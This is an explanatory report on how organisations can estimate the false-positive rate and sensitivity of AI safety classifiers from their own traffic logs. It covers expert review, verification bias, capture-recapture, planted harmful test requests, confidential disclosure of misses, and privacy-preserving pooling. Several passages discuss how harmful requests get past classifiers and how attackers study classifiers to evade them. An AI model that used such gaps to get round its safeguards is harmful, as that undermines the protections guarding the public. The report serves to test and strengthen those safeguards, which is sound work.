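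In a small test, differences between groups can easily be due to chance. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test in which the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It concludes that the classifier is stricter on schoolwork than on virology. But with only 15 questions in each group, a gap that large would arise about one time in ten even if the classifier blocked both subjects at the same rate.

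A customer's log avoids the bias of questions that somebody picked, but it doesn't come with labels for which requests were harmless.

### From a log to an error rate

In a hypothetical example, a research institute's log for one month contains 200,000 requests, and the safeguards blocked 1,000 of them. The institute wants to know how many of those blocks were mistakes.

The institute has to define a wrongly blocked request before anyone reads a conversation. A block on a vaccine researcher's virology question can be correct under Anthropic's policy and still stop legitimate work. The institute knows who asked and why, so it is best placed to judge blocks by whether they stopped legitimate work. It should write the definition down with examples and keep to it, because definitions can vary even within careful research. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of 19 models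 on protein-design questions, defines its main measure in one place as flat refusals plus empty or off-topic answers, and in another as flat refusals plus deflections. It also gives the lowest rate for any model as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another.

Next, the institute counts requests and blocks from the machine-readable signals, leaving out test requests and refusals that the model wrote itself. It may have to look for these signals in more than one place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded Fable 5's fallbacks in a separate log event, so evaluators who read only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

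If two experts each spend five minutes on every block, reviewing all 1,000 would take them a combined 167 hours or so, and reviewing 200 would take about 33. The institute therefore numbers the blocks and has a computer pick 200 at random. Picking the blocks that users had complained about would reintroduce the bias of the complaint counts. If the institute also wants a figure for a small group, such as its virologists, it can draw a separate sample from that group's blocks, then weight each group's results by its share of all blocks when combining them.

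Two experts in the relevant field then judge each blocked request independently. They see the whole request, including any text the software added, and the user's role and project. They don't see each other's verdicts or the category the classifier assigned, because either could sway their decision. Mixing in some allowed requests also helps, because the experts then can't assume that every request they review was blocked.

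Suppose their verdicts come out like this.

| | Second expert: harmless | Second expert: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: harmless | 160 | 8 |
| First expert: harmful | 8 | 24 |

They agree on 184 of 200 blocks, or 92%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who called almost everything harmless would agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

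kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each expert called 84% of the blocks harmless. If they had labelled blocks at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.70. Weidener and colleagues cite 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions on a closely related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, though any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. If kappa were much lower, the definition of "harmless" would need rewriting and the experts would need to start again.

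The experts discuss the 16 disputed blocks, and a third expert decides any that they can't settle. In this example, 10 of the requests are judged harmless and 6 harmful, which brings the total to 170 harmless requests out of 200 blocked. The institute should also publish the number of disputes, because the harmless share would have been 80% if all 16 had been judged harmful and 88% if all had been judged harmless.

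The false-discovery proportion is 170 / 200, or 85%. Because it comes from a sample, it needs an interval. Okonkwo and colleagues and Weidener and colleagues both use the Wilson interval, which stays reliable when a share is close to 0% or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from about 79% to 89%.

The institute scales up the sample to estimate the false-positive rate. If 85% of the 1,000 blocked requests were harmless, the safeguards wrongly blocked about 850. They allowed 199,000 requests, and if nearly all of those were harmless, the rate is 850 / 199,850, or about 0.43%, with an interval of 0.40% to 0.45%. The assumption about the allowed requests has little effect, since the rate would still round to 0.43% even if 2,000 of them had been harmful.

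### Why 85% and 0.43% are both true

Both figures are based on the same 850 mistaken blocks. A security officer can divide them by the total number of blocks to see how likely it is that a blocked employee was doing ordinary work, while a manager can divide them by the number of harmless requests to see how often ordinary work is blocked.

Over 99% of the institute staff's requests go through, but readers who see only the 85% figure could think that the safeguards stop most of them. They could also think that the classifier is useless, although even a good classifier will produce a high figure at a workplace with few harmful requests.

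The 0.43% figure can mislead in the other direction, because it averages over people doing very different work. Suppose the virologists sent 2,000 harmless requests and received 800 of the 850 wrongful blocks. Their false-positive rate would be 40%, compared with about one in 4,000 for everyone else. A head of department who saw only the average would have no reason to think the virologists needed another model.

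### What can distort the estimate

The interval of 79% to 89% treats the 200 blocks as 200 separate pieces of evidence. Real blocks come in bunches. Famulare's six sessions, for example, were six instances of one fault. If the institute's 200 blocks came from 40 sessions with five in each, and the verdicts within a session were strongly alike (a correlation of 0.5), the sample would carry as much information as:

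200 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 67 independent blocks

The interval would then widen to about 75% to 92%. One remedy is to sample one block per session and weight it by the number of blocks in that session. Another is to compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole sessions.

Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for others. The interval around that estimate runs from about 15 to 30 when they allow for similarity among answers to the same prompt, and widens to about 6 to 78 when they allow for similarity among answers from the same model. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system that refused none of 288 legitimate genome-editing plans, which puts the refusal rate below 1.03% with 95% confidence. But 280 of the plans differed only in the name of a gene, and the paper warns that the 288 plans are not independent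 draws from real research.

Per-session figures, such as Anthropic's "under 5%", also depend heavily on session length, as Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If each request independently had a 0.5% chance of being blocked, the rate in the institute's log, 0.5% of one-request sessions would contain a block, compared with 63% of 200-request sessions.

Retries also inflate the count. Anthropic tells users of its apps to edit a blocked message and try again, so one question can leave a string of blocks. According to spokes-wiki, an agent and its sub-agents can also each be refused during a single turn. The institute could group all attempts by one user at one task within, say, an hour, and count each group only once among the requests and once among the blocks. Without this grouping, it is hard to guess whether the measured share of blocks that hit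 harmless requests is too high or too low, because retries by frustrated researchers raise it and retries by attackers testing variations of a prompt lower it.

Some harmless requests never reach the log because people have learned not to send them. After several early blocks, the virologists might cut their requests from 2,000 a month to 200. The institute's overall false-positive rate would then drop from 0.43% to about 0.07%, which would look like a great improvement even though the classifier hadn't changed. AI companies' own advice can have this effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggested rephrasing requests to avoid biology where an application didn't need it, or switching to an older model. In the same guidance, it recommended logging blocked requests to find patterns in false positives. To catch the drop in requests, the institute has to track the number on each topic over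 time and ask staff what they have stopped using the model for.

The safeguard can change during a study. When Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a fallback, but it got a normal answer when asked again within days. But Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers against new threats.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores on the company's benchmarks before and after Anthropic re-released it in July with the new cybersecurity classifier. The software engineering score fell by about 10 points. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from monitoring data, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on professional-services tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. These scores are success rates, so they don't show how many requests were blocked.

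Customers can watch for such changes by sending a fixed set of harmless questions every day and noting when the pattern of blocks shifts. They should then calculate separate rates for the periods before and after each shift, because a monthly average would hide a short-lived fault like the one in Codex, which lasted four days in July.

An AI judge could read all 1,000 blocks in minutes, but agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. Saban and colleagues used two OpenAI models to judge whether answers were correct. The two agreed with each other on 96.2% of 1,570 answers, yet on 130 borderline cases they matched the provisional verdicts only 79.2% and 74.6% of the time. Some of the gap exists because the borderline cases were harder, but disputed blocks are also borderline cases.

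Weidener and colleagues got better agreement from three AI judges made by different companies, with an average alpha of 0.887. Those judges had to decide whether a model had refused, which is much easier than deciding whether a virologist's question was harmful. A judge model's own safeguards may also stop it from reading the requests.

The labels that come with a benchmark may also be wrong. *SciHazard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of benign science questions but only 54.5% of harmful ones. The safeguards may really block benign questions more often, but mislabeled questions could also explain the result, which is a reason to have experts recheck a sample of the labels.

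The institute can still use an AI judge if it measures the judge's errors against the 200 blocks that its experts have settled. Suppose the judge calls 153 of the 170 harmless blocks harmless (90%), but also 6 of the 30 harmful ones (20%). Across all 1,000 blocks, it calls 795 harmless. If h is the true harmless share, then 0.9h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.795, so h is 85%, compared with an uncorrected 79.5%. The correction works only if the judge errs at the same rates on the other 800 blocks. The 20% also comes from only 30 harmful blocks, and the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 37%, so the experts would need to judge more harmful blocks before the institute relied on it.

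## Can logs show how many harmful requests got through?

The institute's sample suggests that about 150 of its 1,000 blocked requests were harmful. To calculate sensitivity, the institute also needs to know how many harmful requests the safeguards missed. Those are among the 199,000 allowed requests, which nobody has read.

A business's logs may contain very few harmful requests, and if they contain none, the business can't measure sensitivity at all. User complaints won't reveal the misses either, because someone who gets help with malware won't report it, though a biologist whose request is blocked may well complain.

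### Why judging only the blocks misleads

If the institute looked only at blocked requests, every harmful request it found would be one the safeguards had caught, so it would calculate their sensitivity as 100%.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with screening tests. A biopsy settles whether a patient has cancer, but usually only patients with worrying scans get one. Studies that count only the patients with biopsies therefore overlook most of the cancers that the scan missed. Statisticians call this verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

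Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. The other 400 have normal scans, and biopsies of 40 of them find 5 cancers. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But at the same rates, there would be about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans and about 67 among the 100 with abnormal scans. The scan would therefore detect about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

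Begg and Greenes, two medical researchers, proposed this way of scaling up. For a traffic log, their correction becomes:

sensitivity = (B × b) / (B × b + A × a)

B is the number of blocked requests, and b is the share of those reviewed that were harmful. A and a are the same quantities for allowed requests.

The correction works if, within each group, blocked and allowed, the reviewed requests are as likely to be harmful as the rest. This would not hold if the institute reviewed only the allowed requests that looked suspicious to a manager. Those requests would be more likely than other allowed requests to be harmful, so the estimate of sensitivity would be too low.

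The correction also fails if nobody reviews any allowed requests, because there are then no results to scale up. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend checking a random sample of the people who test negative. In their data from a prostate cancer trial, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because a computer program had detected a lesion on his scan. The correction had to infer the condition of the other 220 from his result.

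### What it means to find no misses

Suppose the institute picks 3,000 allowed requests at random and has two experts judge each one, as they did with the blocked requests. At five minutes per request, the two experts would spend a total of 500 hours. The estimate would then depend on the handful of requests they judged harmful.

| Harmful requests found in 3,000 | Estimated misses in 199,000 | Estimated sensitivity |
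|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 66 | 69% |
| 2 | 133 | 53% |
| 3 | 199 | 43% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A 2004 study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no false negatives. A single false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which one in ten had the definitive test. The corrected estimates of accuracy were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people who all had that test.

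If reviewers find no harmful requests in a random sample of allowed requests, they therefore need to report an upper limit on the harmful share. If a share p of the allowed requests is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

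For 3,000 requests, the limit is 0.1%. As many as 199 of the 199,000 allowed requests could then be harmful, so the safeguards' sensitivity could be anywhere from about 43% (150 / (150 + 199)) to 100%. The 150 is also uncertain, because it was estimated from a sample of 200 blocks. If the true number were at the bottom of its interval, about 107, the sensitivity could be as low as 35%.

A sample with no misses is good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. If the safeguards had missed 20 requests, the institute would still have about a 74% chance of finding none of them. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, with 520 test prompts, a result of no failures is 0.77 times as likely when the true failure rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%, so it hardly helps to tell the two rates apart. To show that sensitivity was at least 90%,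 the institute would have to review about 36,000 allowed requests without finding a miss, which would take about 6,000 hours.

All this assumes that the experts recognize every harmful request they read. When a drug trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the institute's experts spot only 80% of the harmful requests they read, the limit rises to about 249 misses, and the lower end of the sensitivity range drops to 38%.

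The experts should also mark any harmful request that the model itself declined. The classifier missed it, but the user got nothing dangerous.

### Using a second classifier to find misses

The institute could find more misses in the same number of hours by using its own classifier to choose what the experts read. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a free classifier built for reviewing logs. It scores each request and answer from 0 to 1 in each of 14 categories of harm, and users set the threshold to match the number of alerts they can review. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests in its makers' tests.

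Suppose the safeguards had missed 66 requests. At those rates, the institute's classifier would flag about 10,000 of the 199,000 allowed requests, including 52 of the misses. If the experts read 3,000 of the flagged requests, they would find about 16 misses, compared with about one in 3,000 requests drawn from the whole log. Extrapolating from those 16 to all the flagged requests would show that the safeguards' sensitivity was no higher than about 74%. The experts would learn much less about how low it could be, because the other 189,000 requests might also contain misses. Even if they read a random 3,000 of those and found none, by the rule of three there could still be as many as 189 misses among the 189,000.

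The tool would probably catch fewer than 78.6% of the harmful requests that got through, because requests that have already got past one classifier are likely to be harder to spot than harmful requests in general. It caught 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, and its makers have not yet extended it to agents' records. It did better on answers, catching 93.2% of the harmful ones, which is useful because an allowed request normally has an answer to read. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to choose their thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

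Anthropic carried out a search like this in 2026, after discovering that its biology and chemistry classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors test its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read the human side of about 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorized attacks. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse. The search left few enough transcripts for staff to read, but the result depends on how many harmful requests Sonnet 5 missed, and The Next Web does not mention any check of the transcripts it did not flag.

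### Estimating what both classifiers missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are, including those they never see. A biologist catches some of the fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a later catch includes 60% of the marked fish, it probably includes about 60% of all the fish, so the biologist can estimate the total from the size of that catch.

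The institute could treat its two classifiers as two catches. Suppose the safeguards block 150 harmful requests. The institute's own classifier, run over the whole log, finds 120 requests that experts confirm as harmful, and 90 of them are among the 150. It has therefore found 60% of the harmful requests that the safeguards caught. If it also found 60% of all harmful requests, the total is:

150 × 120 / 90 = 200

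The safeguards' sensitivity is then 150 out of 200, or 75%. The two lists contain 180 different requests, so the other 20 got past both classifiers. Epidemiologists check disease registers the same way. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013*, for example, divides the number of reported cases by a capture-recapture estimate of the true number.

The experts have to remove false alarms before doing this calculation. If 30 harmless requests stayed on the institute's list, bringing it to 150 requests, the estimated total would rise to 250 and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 60%.

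More seriously, the method assumes independence, which means the institute's classifier is just as likely to find a request that the safeguards missed as one they caught. Doctors are more likely to report severe cases of a disease, and those cases may also be more likely to appear on other lists. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that this kind of overlap makes the estimated total too small and the reporting look more complete than it is. Classifiers probably overlap in the same way, because any of them can detect a crude request for malware and all of them may miss a subtle one.

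*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different classifiers miss the same harmful answers. Jev, a commercial classifier, confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 if the classifiers' errors were independent. WildGuard, another open classifier, missed 16.

Their figures show how badly capture-recapture can undercount. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed about 29 of the 267 harmful answers. If every other answer counts as caught, Jev caught 237, Llama Guard 3 caught 238, and both caught 223. The formula then estimates a total of 253 harmful answers, which implies that only one got past both classifiers, when 15 actually did.

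The institute's estimate could be wrong for the same reason. If 100 harmful requests had got past both classifiers, instead of 20, the true total would be 280 and the sensitivity 54%. The institute would have the same two lists and still calculate 75%.

Shared training material is one likely cause of shared blind spots. Ovalle and colleagues trained their classifier partly on data from the makers of WildGuard. A large general-purpose model may not help much either, since the ones Lee and colleagues tried caught at most one of 10 harmful answers that Jev had passed with high confidence.

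A third classifier would let the institute check whether any two of the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. But all three classifiers can still miss the same harmful requests. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) make one of the two lists a random sample of the whole population, which guarantees that the lists are independent. For a traffic log, that means having experts read requests picked at random, which again takes 500 hours and gives a wide range.

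### Planting test requests

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of faults. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put 15 to 29 known faults back into each of four documents and then had professionals inspect the documents. The institute could plant harmful requests in much the same way, but it would need the AI company's written permission because contracts often ban such tests.

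The institute might plant one harmful request for every 1,000 ordinary ones, or 200 over the month, and keep a sealed list of their IDs. The testers would not need to search for misses, because they already know which requests are harmful. If the safeguards block 190 of the 200, their sensitivity to these requests is 95%, with an interval of about 91% to 97%. The institute can also pass the 10 misses to its experts unannounced, among ordinary allowed requests, to see how many they recognize as harmful. Spreading the tests over the month would show whether the safeguards had changed. The institute would have to leave the planted requests out of all its other counts.

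The 95% applies only to requests like the planted ones. Kaur points out that test inputs have to represent what a system receives in real use, and nobody has a list of real attackers' requests to draw a fair sample from. Testers tend to use documented attacks, which the AI company may have trained its classifier to catch, while real attackers keep trying until something works. Testers can't responsibly write the most dangerous requests, so they use milder stand-ins. A single planted request also doesn't test the monitoring that looks for patterns across many conversations.

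Two hundred requests would also be unlikely to uncover a rare weakness. Cunningham and colleagues counted five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries from testers who were trying to break an earlier version of their two-stage system.

When a planted request does get through, the result is easier to interpret. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, explain that a failure proves a system has a weakness, but a system can pass hand-picked tests and still have weaknesses. Hand-picked tests can't be used to estimate an average failure rate, but they can establish that a system falls below a chosen standard on some sizeable group of requests.

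Their method treats each test as a bet that the system will fail. If the system meets the standard for every such group, the auditor can't expect to profit, however she picks her tests, and her chance of ever multiplying her stake by 20 is at most 5%. A gain that large is therefore good evidence that the system misses the standard for at least one group. She can stop testing whenever she likes, and in some of the researchers' experiments about 20 tests were enough.

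Outsiders have run tests on public chatbots. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The office obtained information it judged viable for planning attacks. *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (SOFX, 2026) reports on a larger investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which testers posed as teenagers in hundreds of tests in late 2025. Both investigations found serious failures, but neither gives the rate at which real users' harmful requests get through.

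### Which customers see real misuse?

Platforms that offer a model to anonymous users probably see the most misuse. If 1% of a platform's requests were harmful and the safeguards caught three quarters of them, a random sample of 3,000 allowed requests would contain about seven or eight harmful ones. That is enough for a rough estimate rather than only an upper limit. But the platform may know nothing about its users, so its experts would have to judge dual-use requests from the text alone.

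Security firms see misuse when they investigate break-ins at their clients, and they may sometimes recover an attacker's conversations with a model. They would have to separate these from conversations in which their own staff carried out authorized attacks, which can look the same.

A thief who steals a firm's API key can use it to send harmful requests. These may never appear in the firm's traffic log, because the log includes only requests that pass through the firm's software, and the thief can use the key on another computer. The AI company has a record of the requests but may not notice anything wrong. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks.

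No single customer can see misuse that is spread over many accounts. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack partly by its size, roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. If those were spread evenly over 500 customers, each customer's log would contain about 20 unremarkable conversations. Attackers also use more than one company's models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that attackers in cases OpenAI discovered typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with other models. In such cases, OpenAI can see only the planning.

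Many attackers open their own accounts with the AI company instead of going through a business. That makes them the customer, and they won't volunteer their logs for an audit. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Even a perfect study of businesses' logs would measure sensitivity only for the misuse that passes through those businesses.

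### Reporting a miss without helping attackers

The institute can usually publish a wrongly blocked request without harming anyone, as long as it contains nothing confidential. But publishing a miss could give readers a request that gets past the safeguards, and perhaps the dangerous answer too. The institute's own file of misses poses the same risk, so the institute should limit who can open it.

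Statistics can also help attackers. *UniGuard* (2026) warns that adversaries can use a safety classifier to study its limits and develop better ways to evade it. Ovalle and colleagues published a table of their own classifier's sensitivity by subject, which anyone deciding whether to use that classifier needs. A similar table for the safeguards on a public model would save attackers some work by showing them which subjects to try first.

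It is safer to report a miss to the AI company confidentially, with the full exchange and the request ID, so that its engineers can find the cause. According to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the company updates its classifiers with what it learns from incidents, red-teaming and its bug bounty program, which pays people who report flaws. The Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 led to a new classifier within weeks.

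Confidential reporting also lets the AI company decide whether anyone else hears of the failure, so other customers may keep relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. Security researchers limit this problem by agreeing on a date after which they can publish, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Even then, there is good reason to withhold the text of a request that got past an AI safeguard, because it may also work on other companies' models. The institute could instead publish the number of requests it reviewed, the number of misses, the dates and a broad description of the subject.

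Anthropic's disclosure about its contractor platforms followed a similar order. The gap in its classifiers' coverage lasted until April 2026. The company published the figures in August, partly to prompt other developers to check for the same problem.

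## How could many customers pool their results without sharing conversations?

Pooling would help most when a single customer has too little data. To show that the safeguards caught at least 90% of harmful requests, the institute's experts would have had to read about 36,000 allowed requests without finding a miss. Twelve similar institutes could reach the same standard together if each read 3,000 and none found a miss. Small fields would benefit too. A virology group with 12 blocks a month can't calculate a reliable rate, but 50 such groups have 600 between them.

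Few customers could share their conversations, which may contain unpublished research, patients' details or clients' passwords. But calculating an error rate requires only a few totals for each topic: how many requests the customers sent, how many the safeguards blocked, and how many in each sample the experts judged harmful or harmless.

### Four designs

| Design | What leaves the customer | Whom customers must trust | What others can check |
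|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs sent to one body | Full conversations | The body, its staff and its security | Nearly everything, including each verdict |
| Local adjudication | Counts by topic | Each other's experts, and the body that sees each customer's counts | Whether the counts are plausible |
| Secure aggregation | Counts split into random-looking shares | Each other's experts; one server operator for privacy, all of them for a correct total | Whether each hidden count lies in an allowed range |
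| Sealed computing environment | Encrypted logs | The chip maker and whoever has access to the machine | Which program processed the logs |

Sending raw logs to one organization would give the best data. One team of experts could apply a single standard, remove duplicates, and judge the samples again if the definition of "harmless" changed. But the organization would hold many companies' secrets, along with a collection of requests that got past the safeguards. Privacy law and contracts may also prohibit the transfer.

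Each customer could have its own experts judge its requests and share only the counts, much as health organizations do in Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety network. The main weakness is that experts at different customers may apply different standards. The pool's organizers could test for this by sending every customer the same 50 invented requests and measuring how well the verdicts agree. If two hospitals disagreed on many of the 50, a difference between their error rates might come from their experts rather than the classifier.

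Counts can also reveal secrets. If a drug company's virology requests rose from 50 a month to 5,000, whoever collected the counts could guess that the company had started a new project. Secure aggregation hides each customer's counts even from the people who add them up.

### Adding counts that nobody can see

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) begins with a simple version of secure aggregation. Suppose a bank has 100 wrongful blocks to report, a hospital has 500 and a virology laboratory has 800. Two separate organizations each run a server. All sums wrap around at 10,000, like a four-digit odometer, so 10,100 becomes 100.

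Each customer picks a random number from 0 to 9,999 and sends it to server A. It then subtracts that number from its count and sends the result to server B.

| | True count | Share sent to server A | Share sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 100 | 6,213 | 3,887 |
| Hospital | 500 | 2,908 | 7,592 |
| Virology laboratory | 800 | 9,475 | 1,325 |
| Sum, wrapped at 10,000 | 1,400 | 8,596 | 2,804 |

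Each server publishes only the sum of its own column. The two sums add up to 11,400, which wraps around to 1,400, the correct total. Server A holds only random numbers. Server B's numbers don't reveal the counts either, because a count minus an unknown random number could be anything from 0 to 9,999. The operators could work out the laboratory's count of 800 only by combining their records.

In this simple version, one customer could ruin the total by sending an invalid number. Prio therefore has each customer attach a mathematical proof that its hidden number is valid, and the servers can check the proof without seeing the number. The extra computing is modest. For a survey of 434 true/false questions, each participant's device needed 26 milliseconds, and the servers needed under 2 milliseconds per submission.

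The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is working on a standard for this kind of system. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants and two servers exchange the shares. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the calculations, including the check for invalid submissions. Both documents are still drafts.

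The protocol is designed for many participants, but a pool of companies might be small. If it had only three members, the bank and the hospital could together subtract their counts from the total of 1,400 and learn the laboratory's. Secure aggregation hides the individual counts, but it doesn't limit what people can infer from the total.

### Hiding one person in the total

Suppose the pool's published total of wrongful blocks fell from 1,400 to 1,392 after one researcher withdrew her records. Anyone who knew she had withdrawn them could work out that the safeguards had wrongly blocked her eight times.

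Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise before publication. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition, which compares two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in that one of them lacks a single contribution. In its simplest form, it requires that for every set of possible results S:

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

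The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, including the researcher's records can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so readers can infer little from it about whether she took part.

The Laplace mechanism meets this definition by drawing the noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The probability density of noise z is:

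(1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b), where b = (the most one person can add) / ε

If one user can add at most 10 blocks and ε is 1, the noise scale b is 10. Removing that user shifts the true total by at most 10, so the probability density at any published figure changes by a factor of at most e^(10/10) = e, which is the most the definition allows when ε is 1.

At this scale, the noise is within 30 of zero 95% of the time. For the institute's 850 wrongful blocks, that is an error of up to about 3.5%, which is less than the uncertainty from judging only 200 of its 1,000 blocks. For a group with 12 wrongful blocks, the published count would be too unreliable to use, because the noise would be larger than the true count about 30% of the time and the published count would be negative about 15% of the time.

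The software has to enforce the limit of 10, usually by ignoring any further blocks from the same user. That could badly distort a study of safeguards. If the institute's 800 virology blocks fell on 20 people, 40 each, the software would count only 200 blocks. A limit of 40 would keep all 800 but quadruple the noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can set such limits automatically, at about the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. In an error study, this would trim the counts of the people blocked most often, who matter most.

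Hiding a whole company's contribution takes far more noise than hiding one user's. If one company could add up to 1,000 blocks, the noise scale b would be 1,000, more than the institute's entire count. Bringing the error back to 3.5% would take about 100 such institutes, with 85,000 wrongful blocks between them. A pool of a few dozen companies could realistically use differential privacy to protect individual users, but would have to protect the companies mainly by hiding their separate counts and requiring a minimum number of contributors.

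Every new release also weakens the protection. The ε values of separate releases add up, so twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 give a total of 12 for someone whose records are in all of them. A single report can cover many topics without raising ε if the limit of 10 blocks applies to all the topics together. But each topic's count gets its own noise, so the counts for the smallest topics are the least reliable.

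Who adds the noise also affects accuracy. Adding it once, to the total, is much more accurate than having every participant add its own, because the separate errors accumulate. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give an example in which a million phones heavily randomize their answers before sending them. If 1% of the phones have a certain app, the company collecting the answers will wrongly conclude about a third of the time that none do.

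### Analysis inside a sealed environment

A program running in a trusted execution environment could apply one standard to every customer's logs. This environment is a protected part of a processor and its memory that keeps data encrypted, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the program, which a customer's software can check before releasing the key to its logs.

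*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses such a system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. If a user opts in, their phone encrypts some transcripts and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. Inside the sealed environment, Gemma 3, a small open model, sorts the transcripts by topic. Another program counts the transcripts on each topic and adds noise at ε = 1, and only the noisy totals leave the environment. The code is public, and outsiders can verify that Google is running that code.

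Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee covers each user. But according to Cheu and colleagues, the system treats every upload as a separate contribution, so the stated ε covers a whole user only if their phone uploads once in the period. A pool of companies would also have to decide what its guarantee covers before choosing how much noise to add, since one upload might contain one employee's records or a whole department's.

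A model inside the sealed environment could read every customer's blocked requests and judge them all by the same written instructions. Lagzdin and Ramage propose a similar method for checking the quality of Recorder's summaries. Each customer's experts would still have to measure the model's mistakes on a sample of that customer's requests, as the institute did with its AI judge.

The hardware also has weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that let someone with physical access to a machine extract secrets, and says that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. Customers would therefore still have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

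Google has since combined the two approaches. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system in which phones send encrypted values to a server, which adds them up inside a sealed environment and can decrypt them only after adding. Even if the hardware fails, an attacker can't read any individual's values. Google is applying this to SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, to measure the "true positive" rate of its classifiers without seeing the content that triggered them. This is the closest existing parallel to a pooled study of AI safeguards. But the system only adds numbers, so customers using it would have to judge their requests before sending anything.

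### Summaries of conversations

Counts can measure only what someone decided in advance to count. Systems that summarize conversations could also reveal unexpected kinds of error.

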